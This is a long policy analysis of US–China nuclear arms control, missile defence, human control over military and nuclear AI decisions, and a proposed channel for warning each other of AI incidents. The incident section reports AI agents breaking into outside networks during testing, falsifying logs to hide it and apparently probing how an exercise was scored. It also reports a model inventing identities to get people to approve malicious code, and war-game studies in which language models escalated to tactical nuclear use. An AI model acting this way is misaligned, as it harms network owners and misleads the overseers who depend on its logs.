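Trump was more specific that morning, telling Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building if he cuts his arsenal "by 2,000 weapons". No Chinese official has confirmed the figure, but if Trump was describing a real exchange, Beijing had set a condition for ending its buildup. After such a cut, the United States would still have about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile, nearly three times China's present total. Trump said the cut would be hard for him to make.

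American officials worry about facing two nuclear rivals at once. The United States sized its deployed force under New START, at 1,550 warheads, with Russia in mind. If planners assigned two warheads to each of China's 320 or so new silos, they would need 640, about two-fifths of that force, leaving fewer for Russian targets. In 2023 a bipartisan commission told Congress that the country should prepare to deter both powers at the same time. Xi and Putin have done little to ease that worry since. In May 2026 Putin said ties between Russia and China had reached an "unprecedented level", according to Gulf Today (2026).

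Whether the United States needs more warheads depends on what they are for. If the aim is to retaliate, American submarines that survive an attack can already devastate Russia and China, and the combined size of those countries' arsenals matters less. If the aim is to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched, every new silo increases the number of warheads needed. The threat of such a strike also leads China to build silos.

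Jeffrey Lewis, who helped to expose the first silo field, has pointed to a limit that would not require anyone to cut first: New START's cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher, so the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could all observe it voluntarily. Without inspections, though, suspicion of cheating could make the arrangement unstable. American interest is also doubtful, since Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits after it expired. Russian officials have at times wanted to include Britain and France, which are both reluctant because their arsenals are small.

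### Missile defence

China's main complaint about American forces is about missile defences. The existing system protecting the United States has a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, built to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. For years American policy was to rely on deterrence against the much larger forces of Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against attack by any adversary, including peers. The project, now called Golden Dome, is to have several layers around the world, including interceptors in orbit.

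In their May 2025 statement, China and Russia said the plan would upset the balance between offence and defence. As with the interceptor tests, China fears that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop the surviving missiles. In the table, an 80 percent effective shield raises the chance that no Chinese missile gets through from 0.6 percent to 37 percent. China would need 500 missiles instead of 100 to undo this effect.

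Washington can answer that it has a right to protect its people and that a defensive system does not attack anyone. It can also question the 80 percent figure, which is invented. Decoys can fool interceptors, and interceptors in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the earth, so a working system would need a great many. But silos take years to build and last for decades, so Chinese planners have to consider what the shield might become in that time, as American planners did with the silos.

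The United States could ease the problem by telling China how many Golden Dome interceptors it plans to build, where it will put them and what size of attack they are meant to stop. China could check some of the numbers, since satellites in orbit are hard to hide. Small numbers would reassure China, but large ones would confirm its fears. Openness would therefore help only if the administration were also willing to keep Golden Dome small, and a promise to do so would conflict with Trump's order.

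### Acknowledging mutual vulnerability

An American president could acknowledge in one sentence that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and that Washington will not try to change this. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment argued for such an acknowledgement in 2022. The vulnerability already exists, so admitting it would give up no real protection. Refusing to admit it gives Chinese officials an argument for building more weapons and a reason to avoid talks. If Washington made this statement and Beijing still refused to discuss its forces, other governments would find China's complaint about American policy harder to believe.

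Opponents worry first that if an American president publicly accepts that China could destroy Los Angeles, allies such as Japan may doubt that he would risk the city to defend them. They also fear that Beijing would feel freer to pressure Taiwan, believing that fear of nuclear war would keep the United States out. When both sides feel sure that neither will start a nuclear war, one of them may take more risks short of one. Specialists call this the stability–instability paradox.

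The allied fear is weaker than it first appears, because Chinese leaders already know what their missiles can do and could learn only about American resolve from the sentence. In 1972 Washington accepted strict limits on missile defence in a treaty with Moscow, which left American cities open to Soviet retaliation, and NATO survived. But the United States had hundreds of thousands of troops in Europe, who would have been fighting from the first day. The comparison holds fairly well for Japan, where tens of thousands of American troops are stationed. It is much less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no comparable garrison and no defence treaty with the United States.

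The argument for acknowledgement also has gaps. China might welcome the statement but keep building, since it may have other reasons to want a large force. It would also have good reason to doubt the statement. The next US president could quickly withdraw it, and Chinese generals would not believe it while the United States was expanding Golden Dome.

The acknowledgement's effect on nuclear risk depends heavily on how it changes the chance of war over Taiwan. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance of such a war in the next decade and a 10 percent chance that it would turn nuclear. The overall risk of nuclear war is then 1 percent. If the acknowledgement made both sides calmer in a crisis and cut the chance of a war turning nuclear to 8 percent, it would reduce the overall risk only if the chance of war stayed below 12.5 percent. Even a smaller rise would make a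 conventional war, with many deaths, more likely. Nobody can measure either effect well enough to settle the argument.

This uncertainty is a reason for narrow wording. Washington could consult Tokyo and Seoul, then say that it does not seek to deny China the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and repeat its defence commitments on the same day. It could offer this statement in exchange for something it wants, such as a ceiling on Chinese warheads or regular talks that neither side suspends over other disputes.

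Trump has already signed a statement that nuclear war cannot be won. This comes close to acknowledging American vulnerability, because if a nuclear war with China cannot be won, the United States cannot expect to escape ruinous retaliation. American officials may say that they meant only to condemn nuclear war in general. In the dialogue promised in Shenzhen, Chinese diplomats could ask which interpretation is right, and how many missile interceptors Washington would build if it accepted that it was vulnerable.

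## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and military AI decisions

A promise about nuclear policy, such as no first use, is only useful if the leaders who make it also control the weapons. The United States and China have twice addressed the possibility that AI could weaken that control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. In November 2026, according to one American official, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not take "major military actions" on its own. The second commitment is much broader, but the evidence for it is a television interview.

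### What the leaders agreed

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording commits neither country to anything specific. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), matches the American one on nuclear weapons and adds that humans should have this control "instead of AI".

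The later understanding became public on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to the television channel CNBC, using the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence. Bessent leads on relations with China, Mint reports, but he has no authority over American forces. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three descriptions from the interview, and each would produce a different rule:

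- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Read literally, this covers a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This probably leaves out the ship's gun, but Bessent did not say what "major" means.
- No "major military operation" should be launched without a human. This covers the start of an operation and might leave later strikes to software.

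"Involved" is also weaker than the 2024 wording, "human control." A person is involved if they order a strike, approve one that a machine proposes, or have a limited time to stop one that the machine will otherwise carry out. In the last case, a distracted officer or a broken communications link is enough for the attack to go ahead.

The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the same wording in English. Neither account mentions military or nuclear decisions. Xinhua reported that Xi had said much the same at the White House in September, again without mentioning weapons. Xi may have agreed to more in private, or he may have repeated his usual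 principle and Bessent may have described how he thought it applied to armed forces.

Trump's remarks do not settle the matter. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing. The White House did not respond to The Epoch Times's questions about the agreement, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government appears to have clarified it since.

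### Where AI could enter nuclear command

A nuclear command system goes through six stages between the first sign of an attack and a launch. Satellites and radars detect something (sensing), officers judge what it is (assessment), and staff prepare options (advice). A leader chooses one (decision), a network relays the order (transmission), and crews and missiles carry it out (execution). AI could be used at every stage, but the decision is the only one the two commitments clearly cover.

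| Stage | What AI might do | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Trump–Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out a missile's heat from fires and reflected sunlight | Not covered | Not covered |
| Assessment | Judge whether a track is an attack and who launched it | Not covered | Covered only if a judgment counts as a "military decision" |
| Advice | Rank targets and predict the enemy's response | Not covered | Permitted if a human is involved |
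| Decision | Order a launch or a strike | A human must control it | A human must be involved if the action is "major" |
| Transmission | Route an order around damaged links and check that it is genuine | Unclear | Unclear |
| Execution | Steer a missile or choose a target in flight | Unclear | Unclear; may cover weapons that choose their own targets |

In the best-known nuclear false alarm, the crucial human judgement came at the assessment stage. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had minutes to assess the warning. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. A government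 could give Petrov's job to software today and still honour the 2024 statement, as long as a leader gave the final order, even if that leader relied on the software's assessment.

In a 2022 paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the United States, Britain and France used broader wording, promising to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover Petrov's job and "executing" would cover transmission. Beijing has not accepted this wording, and it would be a natural next request for American negotiators.

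A leader could also decide in advance to launch if a machine detects an attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an American attack killed its leadership. Once activated, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. Soviet designers had also considered a version with no crew. A leader who switched on such a machine during a crisis could claim to have made the decision himself, even though a sensor fault a day later could set off the launch. The 2024 statement does not specify whether this counts as human control. The question matters most for China, which has more reason to fear a strike on its leaders because its force is smaller and its command is centralised.

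### Approval in minutes

A person who gives the final order can still depend almost entirely on a machine, because a nuclear alarm leaves so little time. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that the alert reaches a command centre 4 minutes into an ICBM's half-hour flight, and that sending the order and launching take the last 6 minutes. If officers use 10 of the remaining 20 minutes to check the alarm and 6 to prepare options, the leader has 4 minutes to decide.

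If software checked the alarm and prepared the options in 3 minutes, the leader would have 17 minutes left. This could make a mistaken launch less likely if he used the time to get evidence from another source, such as a different type of radar or a call to the other capital. But if he had only the software's conclusion and a list of options, he could not tell a correct alarm from a false one, and the extra minutes would help little.

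AI is already speeding up conventional targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets. With it, 20 soldiers matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. A human may have approved every attack, but the speed does not show how carefully each person checked.

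*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice even when good evidence supports it. Automation bias tends to be worse with better machines. Earlier research that Kahn and her co-authors cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, apparently because a reliable aid gives them little reason to keep checking.

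Two officers could both satisfy Bessent's description and still differ greatly in how many of the software's mistakes they catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly recommends a strike once in every 50 recommendations. An officer who studies the evidence independently rejects 80 percent of the wrong ones, so about one recommendation in 250 leads to a mistaken strike. An officer who has seen the software be right for months and has two minutes to decide rejects only 5 percent of them, so about one in 53 does, almost as many as if nobody had checked.

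Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to faults in the automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Human control therefore adds a second chance to catch a mistake but does not guarantee a better decision, and it helps only if the person has enough time and evidence to use that chance.

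### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to measure how people respond to algorithmic advice. Respondents had to identify aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the aid was said to be.

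These results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make officers more confident without making them more careful. But the respondents were members of the public, and those in China and Russia all lived in cities. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 finished the test, for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

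Military training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, though they say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the public answered at least two years before the cadets, and young people gained a great deal of experience with AI in between. The cadets also spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, with no lives at stake, so an exhausted officer on a real night shift might behave quite differently. No comparable result exists for Chinese officers.

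Other researchers have let language models play the leaders themselves. Fujimoto and Benz explain that in the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, could send messages, negotiate trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences. The models escalated, but they took peaceful actions more often than aggressive ones. The 2025 study by Xu and colleagues included models built to reason at length before answering, but better reasoning did not remove the dangerous behaviour.

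Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The humans and the models agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions. When a model simulated the discussion inside a team, its imaginary players hardly disagreed, which is a serious weakness in an adviser because part of a staff's job is to object. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

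In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in nearly all of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much further when it faced a deadline. If later models do the same, their advice would be least reliable in a crisis when leaders have only minutes to decide.

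Payne also found that the models' play supported some of Schelling's ideas about commitment, so the models can reproduce the logic of deterrence as well as its dangers. He considers such simulations a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

A war game cannot show how often a real command system would make the same mistakes. The models respond to a written scenario that states or suggests that it is fictional. They don't have to interpret faulty radar or deal with generals who might refuse an order. Human players also know that nobody will die. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, so the more realistic danger is a model that advises a tired officer. To study that, researchers would have to test officers using the software under time pressure and compare the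 results with those of officers working alone.

### Turning the pledge into tasks

The two governments could begin by listing the decisions that humans must make, which would be more useful than calling them "major" decisions. The list might include any use of nuclear weapons, any attack on the other side's nuclear forces, warning satellites or command links, any strike on its territory, and the first shot at a crewed ship or aircraft. Defences that fire at incoming missiles could stay automatic, because no person can react in time. This exemption would have to exclude firing at crewed aircraft, since a system that mistakes an aircraft for a missile could start a war.

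The list also needs a definition of human control. One possible definition would require a named officer who has seen evidence other than the machine's recommendation, has time to reject the recommendation and faces no penalty for doing so. If the officer did not respond, the system would have to do nothing. For nuclear use, the definition should also bar leaders from deciding in advance to let a machine launch later.

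Publishing national rules would then show whether each military has turned the promise into orders. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In papers for United Nations talks, China has objected to weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention for the whole mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour through learning. A weapon that an officer could switch off would fall outside that description. Each country could therefore follow its own rules and still field a weapon that the other considered out of human control.

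American rules may also change. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. A law would reassure Beijing more than an interview, because a later administration could not drop it without a vote in Congress.

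The two militaries could next tell each other how they review an AI system before they use it, including who approves it and who can withdraw approval. This would build on what Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit, when he expected the two sides to share best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking of the AI Dialogue, the government talks on AI announced in September, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Treasury officials cannot explain nuclear procedures, so officers from both militaries would have to attend the talks.

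The United States and China should also brief each other on how their officers perform in tests. In the most informative test, examiners would mix wrong AI recommendations with correct ones during an exercise and count how many of each the officers reject. In a hypothetical case, officers who rejected 16 of 20 wrong recommendations and 4 of 80 correct ones would be adding real judgment. If they instead rejected 1 of the 20 and 4 of the 80, they would be rejecting 5 percent of each kind, and their approval would make no difference to accuracy. A government could report such results without revealing how its software works.

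Finally, officials could rehearse a disputed case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should do this "homework before paying a terrible price". An exercise could begin with an American drone sinking a Chinese patrol boat. Washington says that an operator approved the shot by mistake. Beijing points out that he had 20 seconds to decide, and suspects either that the drone acted alone or that the attack was deliberate. The players would have to decide who calls whom, what evidence the Americans show within a day, and what China does with its own drones while it waits. They would probably discover that neither side had determined in advance which records it could release.

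### Checking compliance

Checking whether software leaves a decision to a person is much harder than measuring a missile. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI. Researchers are trying to explain how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept.

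Even a perfect inspection method would show only how the software worked that day. A military can copy or change a program in seconds, and a single setting might control whether the program waits for human approval. An officer could switch that setting off the day after an inspector checked it.

Inspection would also expose secrets. To confirm that a person controls a launch, inspectors might need to see which sensors feed the system and what evidence triggers an alarm. An enemy who knew this could try to design an attack that the system would miss, or feed it false data. China is unlikely to open its command network because it fears a disarming strike, and the United States would be equally unwilling.

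The two governments could also make more modest checks of people and records. Each side could watch the other's officers use a purpose-built simulator containing no real military software. This would show whether the officers had been trained to question a machine, though not whether they do so on duty. Each side could also log who approved which military action and when, and send the other a daily digital fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from the contents that does not reveal them. After a disputed strike, the accused side could release the relevant entries, and the other could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed them since. The fingerprint cannot prove that the entries were true when written, but a government that wanted to lie would have to falsify them before it knew which strike would be disputed.

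Intelligence agencies would probably still provide most of the evidence of cheating, from intercepted messages, defectors or the behaviour of weapons in exercises. They might miss a violation for years, so neither country should trust the other's commitment enough to leave its own forces more exposed.

### Whether the pledge is worth anything

Sceptics can argue that neither country gave anything up in the 2024 statement, because neither wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, who announced the statement, partly agreed, saying in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing the decision to AI. SIPRI's current assessment, that AI in nuclear command makes no launch or targeting decisions, fits this view. In Schelling's terms, if a country promises not to do something its rival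 never expected, the rival hardly changes its estimate of how likely an attack is.

Sullivan defended the sentence by saying that "you need to start somewhere". It was the two countries' first such joint statement, and he hoped they could build on it. Beijing also seems to have found it harder to accept than the sceptics suggest. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that the agreement followed months of resistance. This does not show that China wanted automatic launches, since its officials may simply have disliked discussing nuclear command with Washington, or giving Biden something he wanted without getting anything in return. If so, agreeing to the sentence was still a small concession, because it made nuclear command a legitimate subject for the two countries to discuss.

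The promise may also become more valuable as AI improves. A government that trusts its software more and fears a faster attack will be more tempted to automate. An official who opposes the change could then cite the leader's own commitment, and the other country could ask why it had lapsed. Such a promise is easier to obtain before either military has built a system it would have to give up.

Nobody can be sure that the 2024 agreement still holds. Sullivan told reporters he had received no assurances that Trump would carry it forward. The Shenzhen declaration did not renew it, and Bessent's account does not mention nuclear weapons separately. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami in December, they could repeat the 2024 sentence in a joint text and add the word "informing" from the American, British and French formula. If either government refused to repeat the original sentence, the other would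 have reason to ask what had changed. If China accepted the sentence but not the addition, American officials would at least know to ask about the role of AI in Chinese early warning.

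## Warning each other of AI incidents

In 2026, American AI systems broke into outside networks while their developers were testing them. A rule about who may order a strike does not help with such incidents. That September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments have not published a definition of the term. Here, an *AI incident* means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether by accident, by acting outside its instructions or through misuse.

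### The September agreement

The agreement takes up a few lines in two documents. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

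The Chinese text calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The American text calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and says the two leaders agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese text doesn't mention such an agreement. The American name could cause trouble if anyone takes it literally, because it suggests that the talks cover only the most advanced systems, but a fairly ordinary one could disable a hospital's computers.

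Neither document defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that it was unclear what notices each side would give. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Washington will therefore probably accept an exchange of warnings more easily than shared rules for AI companies.

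Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first exchange in New York on 20 September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, but the meeting also covered trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a day of trade consultations and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed the alerts and that they would cover national security incidents, according to UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed American export controls in the AI talks.

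According to the Chinese text, the next exchange would take place in November. World Journal gave the date as 27 November and reported that officials were preparing for it through the two countries' trade consultations. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on that date, so it is unclear whether officials met or what they decided.

### Why an accident could look like an attack

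In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, while taking part in a safety exercise. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using software and often the internet. Nearly 700 of the agents joined the intrusion and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

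The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded in a separate investigation that month that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise's scoring worked.

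In June, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website, also during internal training and testing. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes a third case, in which a model from the American company Anthropic invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

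If the same intrusion had hit a Chinese health ministry instead of Hugging Face, investigators there would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers and covering their tracks. With no ransom demand, ordinary criminals would have seemed less likely to be responsible. OpenAI could not have given the true explanation until a week after the intrusion ended, and the claim that software was trying to work out how a test was scored would have sounded like a poor excuse.

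Americans would find a Chinese explanation just as hard to believe. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. An official who believes this will probably treat an accidental intrusion by a Chinese company's AI agent as another attack.

### Defining an incident and setting a threshold

The most detailed proposal for the channel is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually performs worse, and leaves clearly hostile acts by a state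 to other mechanisms.

That last exclusion is sensible but hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows whether an event is hostile. The channel should therefore accept any event whose cause is still unknown, and the two governments can move the discussion elsewhere once they know more.

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about how serious an AI incident should be to warrant a warning. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

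Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a procedure that sorts incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for sharing information or support ("alert"), and the rest. Three kinds of event go straight to the first group even if nobody has been hurt:

- an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
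- somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned;
- the developer loses control of the system.

The model for this rule is the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report every case of smallpox. The procedure also groups small incidents with the same cause, so ten minor intrusions by one faulty agent can count as one large incident.

The table applies each proposal's published wording to three cases and assumes that the affected network is in the other country.

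| Proposal | Large intrusion, as at Hugging Face | Entry to closed parts of a statistics site | AI disables a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo | Notify | Notify | Notify |
| Chan | Only if it does serious damage | No notice | Notify |
| Elmgren and Koh | Only if it endangers life or property | No notice | Notify |
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate if the developer lost control | Probably alert, as a near miss | Escalate if the harm is severe |

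Triolo's threshold would cover the most incidents, but it might produce more notices than the staff could handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country's agents enter 2,000 foreign systems a year without permission and ten of these cases are serious. The other country's duty officer would receive more than five notices a day, and only one in 200 would be about a serious case. Chan's threshold avoids this, but the warning would come after the harm, when the victim may already have decided who was to blame.

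As a compromise, officials could send an immediate notice when an agent enters a government, military or hospital network or another essential service, or when its developer has lost control of it. They could report the remaining cases in a weekly list, which would also keep both offices in the habit of exchanging messages.

The United States and China need to decide separately whether their channel should cover military systems. When Gomez and colleagues tested their procedure on ten incidents, they excluded a case of military AI targeting because the procedure follows existing regulations, which don't cover military uses. If the two countries copied that exclusion, their channel would omit some of the accidents most likely to start a fight.

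### Getting reports from companies

A government can't warn anyone about an incident that a company has kept to itself. Triolo therefore thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that a threshold for such a response works only if it is clear who has which data at each stage. For example, a developer may see that its AI agent has left the test environment but not know what it has damaged, and an affected hospital may not know what caused the damage it sees.

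American reporting law so far comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Gomez and colleagues criticise it because most of its triggers require confirmed harm. The law counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. There is an exception to the harm requirement for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have missed the harm thresholds, and lawyers could argue for months about whether falsified logs met the exception.

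The deadlines are also too long for a crisis. SB 53 normally allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, while Chinese rules require rapid reporting of serious incidents. Both American laws send reports to state authorities, who have no role in warning Beijing. The federal government would need its own rule requiring reports within hours.

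Companies will also hesitate to report a suspected incident because doing so may lead to lawsuits and investigations. A partial remedy is to follow aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Congress could similarly bar the use of a prompt and honest first report as evidence against the company, while keeping penalties for concealment.

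Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because AI is advancing quickly and the negotiations will take time. Even an incomplete system would let the victim of an incident ask the other government whether it knows anything about it.

### Choosing the offices

Bessent and He can negotiate a channel, but neither leads an office that could interpret server logs at any hour. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests new models with their developers. The State Department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges messages with Moscow. Elmgren and Koh propose that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, run the Chinese end.

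These offices might not have enough authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, including the ministries of foreign affairs, state security and public security, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Several American agencies are competing for the same role. Each government would therefore have to give its duty office a written right to demand information from other agencies.

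The offices would be civilian because Elmgren and Koh expect military institutions to be more vulnerable to political disputes, as the unanswered defence calls of 2022 and 2023 suggest. They note that a call on the Defence Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice, which is much too long to wait while an AI agent is still active. An earlier proposal in Lawfare favoured one line for civilian and military AI, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. That would avoid arguments about which line to use, but China could cut off warnings about both civilian and military AI by suspending military contacts. The civilian office could instead handle all first notices and pass those involving armed forces to the military duty office.

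Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Its members would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea, which they cite as evidence that narrow, regular talks can last. But Beijing cancelled those consultations in August 2022. The notification channel should therefore have its own standing instructions, so that staff keep sending notices even if a government cancels the meetings.

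### The first notice and the follow-up

A first notice has to go out before anyone fully understands the incident. The table shows one possible sequence, with illustrative deadlines.

| Message | Deadline | What the sender includes | What the sender may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 6 hours after a company or agency has good reason to suspect an incident | Affected network, time, observed activity, whether it continues, a contact | Cause, name of the model |
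| Update | 24 hours after the first notice | Steps taken to stop the system; signs that help the other side find it | Design of the developer's safeguards |
| Closing report | 30 days after the first notice | Cause in general terms, known damage, changes made | Code, model weights, intelligence sources |

The channel also needs a message for asking about an incident, because the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did. The other government should be able to answer "ours", "not ours" or "still checking". If China had asked Washington on 17 July about a similar intrusion, an honest official who consulted OpenAI might have replied that no American company was involved, which would have looked like a lie three days later. Officials should therefore say "not ours" only after the likely companies have searched their records.

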